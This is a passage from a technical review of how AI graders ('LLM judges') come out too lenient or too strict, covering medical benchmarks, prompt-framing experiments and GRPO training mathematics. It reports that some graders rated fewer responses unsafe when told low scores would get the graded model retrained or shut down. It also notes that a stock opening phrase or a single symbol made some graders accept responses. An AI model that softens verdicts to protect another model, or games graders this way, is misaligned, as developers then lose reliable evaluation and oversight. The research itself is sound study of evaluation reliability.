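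*PatientAgentBench*, a benchmark from Amazon, found strictness. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, tested AI assistants that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and request prescriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and the benchmark used the average of their scores. Eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations, each covering three of the dimensions. The AI panel's average differed from theirs as follows:

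| Dimension | AI panel minus clinicians |
|---|---|
| Clinical safety | −0.95 |
| Accuracy in carrying out tasks | −0.67 |
| Triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care) | −0.52 |
| Completing the patient's request | +0.22 |

The panel of AI graders was strictest on safety and lenient only on whether the assistant did what the patient asked, the opposite of the pattern expected if leniency grows with the stakes. The rubric may partly explain this, because it requires a safety score of 1 for certain failures, such as missing emergency symptoms or not giving a suicidal patient a crisis hotline. The AI graders may have applied that rule more literally than the clinicians did.

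The choice of conversations may also have exaggerated the panel's strictness. Vatanparvar and colleagues prioritized conversations with extreme scores, presumably the panel's own, since the clinicians had not yet scored anything. A conversation that the panel failed is more likely than average to be one it marked too harshly, so oversampling failures makes the panel look stricter than it is. Oversampling top scores has the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one, because average safety scores were closer to 5 than to 1 for nearly all the assistants.

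The panel's scores also varied with the severity of the patient's illness. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the assistant, averaged 4.18 with mildly ill patients and 4.29 with severely ill ones, while the weakest assistant fell from 3.17 to 3.00. Vatanparvar and colleagues conclude that strong assistants handle severe cases better. More lenient grading of severe cases could also explain Claude's higher score, but not the weakest assistant's lower one. Separate clinician scores for mild and severe cases would show which explanation is right.

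### Six graders on German clinical texts

The most detailed medical comparison, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026), tested six open models on texts from a German university hospital. Pakull and colleagues chose open models because European privacy law limits what patient data hospitals can send to outside companies. Each model graded with three prompts. One contained only the criteria, another added the rules used to train the human raters, and the third added example judgments. They also tried a majority vote of three models.

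The audit covered three formats of grading:

- **Scores.** Clinicians and graders scored 202 AI-written summaries of medical reports and nursing records, mostly on five-point scales.
- **Choices between two texts.** They compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one version by a doctor and one by an AI model.
- **Pass or fail.** They looked for errors in 710 sections of AI-written letters that explained a cancer team's recommendations to patients. Two oncologists had marked the errors and graded their severity. A section counted as faulty if either oncologist had found a major or critical error.

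The graders varied widely in their ability to find errors. Given the human raters' rules, MedGemma, a Google model with extra medical training, caught only 13% of the faulty sections, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B caught 89.8% (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%).

Qwen3-235B achieved this partly by being strict. It also flagged many sound sections, which gave it the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the oncologists, 0.52, of any combination of model and prompt. The published figures suggest that about 90 sections were faulty and that it flagged roughly a third of the others. A version of the same model that reasons before answering caught only 62% of the faulty sections, but more of its flags were correct. A hospital that wanted few missed errors would prefer the stricter version, even though it ranks last on the usual agreement statistic. The typical grader's high agreement, about 0.84,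 mainly reflects how few sections were faulty.

Pakull and colleagues replaced the experts with a well-performing AI grader in each format and counted the conclusions that changed. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the summaries given example judgments, 57.2% of its scores differed from the experts' consensus. The errors were mostly systematic, and the table gives the average offset of the model's scores on five criteria.

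| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The leniency on accuracy is the most worrying, since an inaccurate summary can lead directly to the wrong treatment. But leniency did not consistently grow with the stakes. The largest offset, +1.31, was for the conciseness of the report summaries, and the grader was strict about thoroughness, even though an omission can also harm a patient.

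In the comparisons of discharge summaries, gpt-oss-120b picked a different winner from the experts 41.7% of the time (27% to 58%). The experts preferred the doctor's version in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI version in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. gpt-oss-120b never declared a tie and chose the AI version in 33.7%. When Pakull and colleagues reversed the order of the two texts, all six models were more likely to switch to the AI version than to the doctor's. Qwen3-235B had written the AI summaries, but some of the other models favored them even more than it did, so self-preference cannot be the main reason for the tilt toward AI text. A general preference for AI-written text might also help explain why AI graders are lenient with AI work but strict with students' essays.

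Better instructions did not reliably help. Giving the models the human raters' rules made all six models' scores less accurate but helped four of them find more errors. Adding example judgments raised one model's error detection by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model in all three formats, and the majority vote brought no measurable gain.

Pakull and colleagues also report that, when scoring summaries, the graders diverged from the experts most where the experts agreed with one another. The statistic behind this finding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, exaggerates the pattern, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that graders fail on the clearest cases. The divergence measures how little two sets of scores overlap, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for no overlap. If four experts all give a summary a 4 and the grader gives it a 5, the divergence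 is 1. If the experts instead give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the divergence is only 0.55, even though the grader's 5 is still one point above their median.

However, the average distance between the graders' scores and the experts' median, in either direction, fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose, and graders were not further off on unanimous cases. Those cases are still important, because clinicians have the least reason to double-check a grade on a text that looks clear-cut.

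The audit shows that even a good grader can miss one in ten serious errors, and that a poor one can miss most of them. It does not show whether graders miss serious errors more often than minor ones, because Pakull and colleagues did not count minor errors as faults.

### Conversations about suicide

VERA-MH is an open benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the benchmark's AI grader with clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. An AI model played users from ten profiles with different levels of suicide risk, and three chatbots provided the responses.

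Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. For each question they chose "best practice," "suboptimal but low potential for harm," "high potential for harm" or "not relevant." GPT-4o graded the same conversations using the same form.

Comparing each of GPT-4o's 450 ratings with those of three clinicians gives 1,350 pairs. In 61 of them, GPT-4o gave one of the two milder ratings when the clinician rated the potential for harm as high. In 53, the reverse was true. The errors were almost balanced overall.

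Dividing the errors by the number of chances to make them gives a different result. Clinicians saw high potential for harm 322 times and gave a milder rating 868 times. GPT-4o underestimated 19% of the severe ratings and overestimated 6% of the milder ones. This gap mostly reflects the rarity of severe ratings, rather than leniency that grows with the stakes. GPT-4o gave a severe rating in 294 of the pairs, and the clinicians were milder in 18% of those, so the same reasoning would make the clinicians lenient compared with GPT-4o.

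A fairer test compares how often GPT-4o gave its top rating, "best practice," to severe and to mild mistakes. The published counts imply that it gave this rating to 7% to 12% of the behavior that clinicians considered highly harmful and to at most 9% of the behavior they considered suboptimal. These ranges overlap, so the study gives no clear sign that GPT-4o was more lenient toward severe mistakes.

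The clinicians also disagreed with each other. When one found high potential for harm, another gave a milder rating between 10% and 18% of the time, judging again from the published counts. GPT-4o's rate of 19% is higher, but perhaps only slightly.

Bentley and colleagues also compared four AI graders with the clinicians' majority rating, which identified 106 cases of high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the fewest of these, 82 (77.4%). GPT-5.2 caught the most, 90 (84.9%), and missed 16. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

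GPT-4o also erred in opposite directions on different questions, though its ratings were nearly balanced overall. It was stricter than the majority on guiding users to human help, giving a harsher rating in ten cases and a milder one in four. On the limits of AI, clinicians saw high potential for harm in 37 of 270 ratings (14%), while GPT-4o saw it in 3 of 90 (3%). Most of the difference came from chatbots that diagnosed the user with a mental illness, which clinicians objected to 27 times and GPT-4o once. A developer who relied on GPT-4o would rarely learn that a chatbot was diagnosing users, even though the overall figures show no bias.

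Agreement was highest when the user was in the most danger. In an early version of the paper, Bentley and colleagues reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 for users at imminent risk of suicide, 0.77 for high risk, 0.83 for low risk and 0.33 for no risk. The last figure comes from only nine conversations. Agreement was also higher when users spoke openly about suicide, so the grader may do worse when a user is in danger but doesn't say so openly.

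These figures concern the danger to the user, which is different from the seriousness of the chatbot's mistake. A chatbot can respond well to someone at imminent risk and badly to someone at low risk. Agreement also doesn't show whether the grader's remaining errors were lenient or strict. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and had trained together on the rubric, so other clinicians might agree less with one another and with the grader.

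### How central tendency can look like leniency toward severe cases

Graders that avoid the ends of the scale will overrate the most dangerous work whether or not the stakes affect their judgment. Suppose experts and a grader score 100 answers from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (excellent), and the grader never uses the two end scores:

| Experts' score | Number of answers | Grader's score | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
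| 1 | 10 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | −1 |

The grader looks strict overall, with an average offset of −0.4, but it overrates every dangerous answer by a full point. A study of only the dangerous answers would find it lenient. So the average safety offset in *PatientAgentBench* doesn't rule out leniency toward the worst conversations.

A release gate with a pass mark of 2 would let through all ten dangerous answers, while a pass mark of 3 would stop them all. The grader still ranks the answers correctly, so a developer who knew the scores were compressed could correct for it.

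The graders in the clock-drawing study by Zhang and colleagues compressed their scores in this way. The compression remained when the researchers showed GPT-5 thirty example drawings, five for each score, and also when they removed the clinical terms from the prompt. The second result counts against the idea that a medical setting makes graders less likely to give the worst score, although a model might recognize the clock test from the drawing alone.

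The compression caused the graders to miss few impaired patients. On this test, a score of 3 or less suggests cognitive impairment, so a drawing whose score moves from 0 to 1 still counts as a warning sign. As the table shows, most of the graders erred in the other direction, by flagging unimpaired patients.

| Grader | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
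| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 69% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, overrated the worst drawings but was very strict at the cutoff that matters for screening. Drawings count as "impaired" here if human raters scored them 3 or less, so the figures measure agreement with those raters, not with a diagnosis. The drawings also came from patients, not from an AI model.

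Not all graders avoid the ends of the scale. In the arthritis study, GPT-5 gave mostly top scores for safety, along with two of the lowest possible. But even a grader that uses the full scale can appear lenient toward the worst work. It can't score below the bottom of the scale, so any error on outputs that deserve the lowest score must be lenient. Experts will also have marked some of the lowest-scored outputs too harshly, and an accurate score for those would look lenient by comparison.

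Scores from a second group of experts would help separate these effects from real leniency. If the second group scored the worst outputs as far above the first group's scores as the AI grader did, the gap would be little evidence that the grader is lenient. If the AI grader scored those outputs higher than both groups did, it would be more lenient than the experts on severe cases. Researchers would then need to make the same comparison on mild cases to find out whether its leniency grew with the stakes.

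### Why rare severe errors make the question hard to settle

Severe errors are rare in most collections of medical output, so most studies contain too few to measure a miss rate precisely. A grader that caught all 20 severe errors in a study could still miss as many as 14% in the long run.

Comparing how often a grader misses severe and mild errors takes even more data. If a grader misses 20% of severe errors and 10% of mild ones, a study needs about 200 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If 2% of outputs contain a severe error, experts would have to read about 10,000 outputs to find 200.

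None of the medical studies comes close to this. The German letters contained roughly 90 faulty sections, so the interval around the 10.2% miss rate runs from 5% to 18%. The suicide-risk study had 106 severe ratings, but they came from 90 conversations based on only ten user profiles. Because several ratings could come from the same conversation, they carry less information than 106 independent cases would. The arthritis study had ten cases in all.

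Researchers can deliberately include more severe cases. Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of more than 63,000 clock drawings for testing, and only 97 of those, less than 1%, had a score of 0. They used all 97 and about 100 drawings for each of the other scores, which gave them enough of the worst drawings to reveal the compression. However, the average offset in such a sample does not apply to ordinary use, because the worst drawings are far more common in the sample than among real patients.

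If researchers use an AI grader to search for severe cases and send only the outputs it flags to experts, they will leave out the dangerous ones it wrongly passed, and its miss rate will look too low. Experts can avoid this by also reviewing a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed. Researchers can also insert errors of known severity into otherwise sound texts, which provides as many severe cases as a study needs, though these errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

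## Experiments that change one thing about the grading task

Researchers use controlled experiments to identify causes of leniency that comparisons with experts do not establish. They either keep the graded text the same and change one thing around it, or set the quality of the text in advance, so that if the scores change, they know why.

Missing information is the clearest cause of leniency in these experiments. Graders pass many errors that they catch when given the correct answer or the source document. Telling graders about the consequences of their verdicts also made some more lenient, but the average effect was small.

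### Telling graders what their verdicts will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders are more lenient when told how their scores will affect the model they are grading. Three graders each marked 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt did not mention consequences. In the other three conditions, the researchers told the graders that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

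The responses were safe answers, refusals, clearly harmful answers, or borderline answers that presented dangerous information as general knowledge. Most were responses to harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. On those benchmarks, unsafe ratings fell most for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It rated 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe in the baseline condition and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, a difference of about 15 answers in 150. Gupta and colleagues had expected that framing to make graders stricter.

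The average effect was much smaller. The table shows the average change in the share of responses rated unsafe across the three graders and three framings, calculated from the published results.

| Type of response | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −2.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Borderline answers | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Clearly harmful answers | −2.2 points | −0.8 points |
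| Refusals | −0.6 points | 0.0 points |

Borderline answers moved most on both benchmarks, but WildGuard shows little leniency overall. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each grader and framing across the two benchmarks, but their detailed results give average falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. They also count 58 of 72 results as zero or lenient, while their tables contain 56, made up of 46 falls and 10 results with no change. The other 16 are rises. Falls outnumber rises by almost three to one, but the 72 results are not independent, because all three framings share a baseline. If a grader was unusually strict in the baseline run, all three framings would look lenient.

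Leniency did not grow with the stakes. The threat of permanent shutdown lowered the unsafe rate by 1.3 points on average, less than the threat of retraining (2.2 points). It is unclear whether the consequences themselves caused the effect, because every framing also made the prompt longer, and Gupta and colleagues did not test adding a passage on an unrelated topic.

The pattern was different on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. DeepSeek-V3 rated fewer flawed answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned release (61.3%, down from 73.8%), but it rated more refusals unsafe when the prompt mentioned shutdown (66.3%, up from 55.0%).

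Gupta and colleagues also searched the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only grader that produced any, for words connected with the framings. They found none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that developers can't detect the effect by reading a grader's reasoning. That may be right, but the search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production." Thousands of discussions of harmful requests would normally contain a few of these words by chance, so a count of zero may mean the search didn't work properly.

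All three graders were open models released in 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may react differently, particularly since some of them often recognize when they are being tested.

### Ratings of CEOs and job applicants

Economists have long studied leniency in human managers, who rarely give employees the lowest ratings. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested GPT-5-mini for similar leniency in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper for the labor economics network IZA. They first asked the model to rate the 2024 performance of the CEOs of about 500 large American companies. On a general scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding," about 60% of the CEOs received the middle rating and almost none received the lowest.

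Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give a 1 to CEOs in the worst fifth of the group, a 2 to those in the next fifth, and so on. It gave a 1 to one CEO (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4% of them. The average rating was 3.57, but would have been 3 if the model had followed the instruction. A difference in standards can't explain the high ratings, because one-fifth of the CEOs must belong in the worst fifth.

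Uncertainty explains part of the result. The prompt contained only the CEO's name and company, and a rater who knows little about someone can reasonably choose a middle rating. But uncertainty should make top ratings as rare as bottom ones, and top ratings were much more common.

For a second test, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model rated them. Rating one application at a time on the general scale, it gave most of the worst ones a 2 or a 3. Rating applications together changed the results, but in opposite directions for the two groups:

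| Prescribed distribution, five rated together instead of one | CEOs | Job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings | Wider | Wider |
| Average rating | Rose by 0.11 | Fell by 0.49 |
| Share in the lowest fifth | 0.8% | About 20% |

The job ratings also became more accurate, with the average distance from the intended quality falling from 0.68 points to 0.53. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger. With the CEOs, that was a preference for the middle of the scale, and with the applications it was leniency. A simpler explanation is that the applications contained text to compare, whereas the list of CEOs contained only names. The accuracy figures also depend on how well GPT-5-mini followed its instructions when writing the applications. If an application meant for the bottom fifth came out mediocre, a rating of 2 was correct but counted as an error.

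The third test had an objective answer. Workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images. Raters saw one page out of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated each worker's overall percentage of correct entries. Human raters gave scores 9.7 points higher, out of 100, when they knew the score would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's scores did not change, and they almost exactly matched the best statistical estimate.

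This seems to conflict with the results of Gupta and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Grading a percentage calculated from a page of results takes little judgment compared with grading a borderline answer about household chemicals. Consequences may affect graders only when the correct verdict is unclear. The studies also used different models, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

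### Writing style, rubric order and score labels

Informal or ungrammatical writing lowers scores on essays. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways that were meant to keep its content the same. Two open models scored every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar and informal language. The essays still lost points:

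| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve changes was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. But both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, which left little variation to detect. The content of an essay is also harder to keep fixed, because clear wording is part of a good argument.

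The style penalty may help explain why AI graders are often strict on student essays but lenient on AI work, which is usually polished. Jadhav and colleagues rewrote only good answers, so their results don't show that polish raises the grades of bad work.

Changing the rubric order or score labels alters many individual scores but doesn't reliably raise or lower them. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score responses from four benchmarks on a five-point scale. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1, or in random order, changed 19% to 46% of the scores, depending on the grader and benchmark. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%. Most of these scores moved by only one point, and the overall distribution stayed much the same for four of the five models. DeepSeek-V3 was an extreme case, giving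 the top score to more than half of the responses before any changes to the prompt.

When Li and colleagues included an example answer with a score between 1 and 4 in the prompt, three of the graders tended to give the response they were grading a similar score. A low-scoring example therefore makes these graders stricter, and one with a 4 can make them more lenient toward weak work. An example with full marks did not have this effect, and it brought the graders' scores about as close to human scores as any prompt in the study.

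### Graders without the answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues suggested that graders accept wrong answers to math problems because they can't solve the problems themselves. Asking the grader to work out the solution before giving its verdict did not always help, because the grader often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. To avoid this, they had the grader solve the problem before it saw the answer, then use that solution as a reference.

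This works only if the grader's own solution is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference solutions that GPT-4 had written for that benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

Krumdick and colleagues then measured how much a correct reference helps a grader. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the six models graded the answers with no reference, with their own solution as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table shows each grader's agreement with the analysts, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions the grader had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

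| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Answered incorrectly: own solution | Answered incorrectly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
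| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five graders did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. This doesn't prove that ignorance was the cause, because hard questions may also have answers that are hard to grade. Adding a human reference provides better evidence because the graded answers stay the same. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts from 0.21 to 0.67 on the questions it had answered incorrectly, while giving it its own solution made almost no difference. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated because the analysts had used the same references to mark the answers.

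In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that, across three languages, graders without a reference answer tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human ones.

Reference answers do not completely solve the problem, since a grader may rely on its own knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the grader had learned in training.

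Withholding a source document from a grader has much the same effect as withholding the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range, but it replied that the passages did not contain the answer. In three separate runs, a grader that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the grader also received the passages, it caught the error.

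The same was true on a larger scale when Kumar and colleagues tested three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a benchmark that labels statements as supported or unsupported by a source. The graders' accuracy figures correspond to a Youden's J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. The cheapest grader would therefore be far more useful with the source than the most expensive one without it.

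Giving a grader the wrong material can make it too strict. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a plausible but unrelated document, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even correct material can make grading worse when many answers are acceptable. Adding a good reference summary to a news article canceled 82% of the gain in precision from the article, perhaps because graders treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

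### Wrong answers from stronger models

Graders accept more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then grade one another's solutions without a reference answer. To make the comparison fairer, they measured false accepts only on problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

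One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all graders accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from stronger models, in all three subject areas: mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Acceptance of correct solutions was already high for weaker models and rose only slightly for stronger ones.

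Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistakes that stronger models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, whereas stronger models may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to the wrong answer. An AI grader that searched the solutions for surface errors did find fewer in those from stronger models.

Errors in the answer key may also contribute. Stronger models give fewer wrong answers, so a larger share of the answers that the key marks as incorrect are actually correct, and a grader would be right to accept them. But this is unlikely to account for a jump from 32% to 83%.

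Newer graders have the same weakness. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

This is evidence against the common assumption that a grader's error rates are fixed. A developer who measures a grader's false-accept rate on one model's answers may underestimate the rate for a stronger successor. The successor's score could then be too high even though the grader has not changed.

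### Which explanations have causal support

Missing knowledge is the explanation for leniency with the strongest support, because adding the answer or the source to an otherwise identical task lets graders catch errors they had passed. But missing knowledge doesn't always make graders lenient. Zhou and colleagues found that harder problems mainly made graders reject more correct solutions, with no consistent effect on false accepts. The graders often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were grading. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake.

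The direction may depend on what the grader uses in place of the missing knowledge. If it works out its own answer and gets it wrong, it will reject correct work. If it has nothing to compare the answer with, as in the house example, it has to rely on how the answer reads.

Experiments partly support the idea that graders rely on plausibility. The style experiment by Jadhav and colleagues shows that wording can change a score, though only downward and mainly on essays. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, provides more direct evidence. It describes experiments in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to make some graders accept a response, though others were much less susceptible.

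The evidence from stronger models is weaker because their mistakes differ in many ways besides polish. A direct test would take one wrong solution and add or remove surface errors while leaving the main mistake in place. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also offers plausibility as an explanation. It suggests that ratings bunch near the top of the scale because most responses seem strong on their own, which is a reasonable interpretation but not an experimental result.

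The idea that training makes graders too agreeable is still conjecture. Gupta and colleagues speculate that training on human preferences taught models to avoid conflict, which could explain why even the prospect of release to millions made them more lenient. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learned leniency from human writing, which rarely judges people harshly. Neither group tested its explanation. A general tendency to be agreeable also would not explain why many graders are strict on student essays.

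Researchers could test whether the leniency comes from human writing or from preference training by having the same model grade the same work before and after preference training. The leniency should already be present before that training if it comes from human writing, and should appear only afterward if it comes from the training.

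## Calculations of what a lenient grader does to training and to release decisions

The effects of a grader's errors depend on how a developer uses the grades, and simple arithmetic can predict many of them. In a widely used form of reinforcement learning, giving every answer the same bonus has no effect. Leniency harms this kind of training when it narrows the gap between the rewards for good and bad answers, or when the model can learn to produce a kind of bad answer that always passes. At a release gate, the number of bad outputs that get through is proportional to the false-accept rate.

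Most of the examples below use two imaginary graders. The lenient one, from the first worked example, accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, so its J is 0.21. The strict one accepts 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so its J is 0.55.

### Why a constant offset cancels in training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training models to reason. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the grader scores them all. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

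advantage = (r − m) ÷ σ,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four answers deserve 4, 5, 7 and 8 points out of 10. Their average is 6, and their advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. A grader that adds two points to every score gives them 6, 7, 9 and 10. The average also rises by two and the spread stays the same, so the advantages don't change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a proof that any such constant cancels. The nearly uniform offset of half a point in the payment-risk study would therefore do little harm in this kind of training.

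Dividing by σ also cancels uniform compression. If a grader squeezes all its scores toward the middle of the scale by the same factor, the differences between answers shrink, but σ shrinks in proportion. In the versions of GRPO that leave out the division, compressed scores would make the updates smaller.

The cancellation fails if the bonus differs between answers to the same prompt, for example because the grader favors polished writing. It also fails when scores reach the top of the scale. A grader that added four points in the example would have to give 8, 9, 10 and 10, so the policy could no longer learn that the fourth answer was better than the third. This is a risk with graders that give the top score to more than half of all responses, as DeepSeek-V3 did in one of the experiments on score labels.

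### Why J sets the size of the training signal

With pass-or-fail grading, the reward is 1 if the grader accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let t be the share of good answers that the grader accepts and f its false-accept rate. A good answer then earns t on average and a bad one earns f, so the expected gap between them is

t − f = J.

The same result can be written as a formula for any answer, as in *Checking the Checkers*:

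expected reward = f + J × (1 if the answer is good, 0 if it is bad).

The first term is a bonus that good and bad answers both receive, so subtracting the group average removes it. The policy learns only from the second term. The lenient grader gives good answers 0.21 more reward than bad ones, and the strict grader gives them 0.55 more. The strict grader's gap is 2.6 times as large, even though it rejects 40% of the good answers.

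GRPO's division by σ changes this comparison somewhat. Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that the expected gap in advantage between good and bad answers is J ÷ σ. If g is the share of the policy's answers that are good, the grader accepts a share a = g × t + (1 − g) × f, and σ is the square root of a × (1 − a). The table applies this formula to large groups of answers.

| Share of answers that are good | Perfect grader | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
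|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

The lenient grader does worst when the policy is weak, because most of the answers it accepts are then bad. It nearly catches up when 90% of the answers are good, because it then accepts almost everything. This makes σ small, and dividing by σ magnifies the few remaining differences.

The division also magnifies errors. If the grader accepts seven answers in a group of eight, the rejected answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others has 0.38. When 90% of answers are good, 59% of the answers the lenient grader rejects are good. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because bad answers are much more common among rejected answers than among accepted ones, but many individual updates discourage good work.

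### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad and colleagues use the gap in advantage to predict the course of training. Let b be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a prompt, and η (eta) a constant for the speed of learning. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [b × (1 − b)]².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens:

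- **J above zero.** Bad answers become steadily rarer, and in the long run they disappear.
- **J at zero.** The grader accepts good and bad answers equally often, so the policy drifts without improving.
- **J below zero.** The grader accepts bad answers more often than good ones, and training makes the policy worse until nearly all its answers are bad.

By this account, training with either imaginary grader eventually produces a perfect policy. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

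Their equations imply a much longer delay late in training. With a perfect grader, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so reducing it to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps. If the grader sometimes rejects good answers, the share falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, and the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many. If the grader accepts some bad answers but never rejects good ones, the share still falls at the faster rate.

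False accepts do more damage early in training, when most answers are bad. This may explain a result from Rad and colleagues, whose training runs began with a model that solved about 13% of problems. Runs with a grader that made only false accepts did slightly worse than runs with a grader that had the same J but made only false rejects.

The prediction that the policy eventually becomes perfect depends on strong assumptions. The policy must already give a good answer occasionally, since training can't reinforce something that never occurs. The updates must be small and use freshly sampled answers, and the equation describes only an average over many samples. The model also treats each prompt separately, so J must be positive on every prompt, not just on average. A grader with a J of 0.5 on 80% of prompts and −0.2 on the rest has an average J of 0.36, but training would make the policy worse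 on the remaining 20%.

Many training runs also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. According to Rad and colleagues, training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a low J reduces final accuracy as well as training speed. Suppose the penalty is strong enough that training with a perfect grader would reduce bad answers only from 50% to 7%. With the same penalty, solving the balance equation gives 17% bad answers for the strict grader and 22% for the lenient one.

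The most important assumption is that a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Every bad answer then has the same chance of passing, so the policy can't learn to favor bad answers that are more likely to pass.

### Groups that carry no signal

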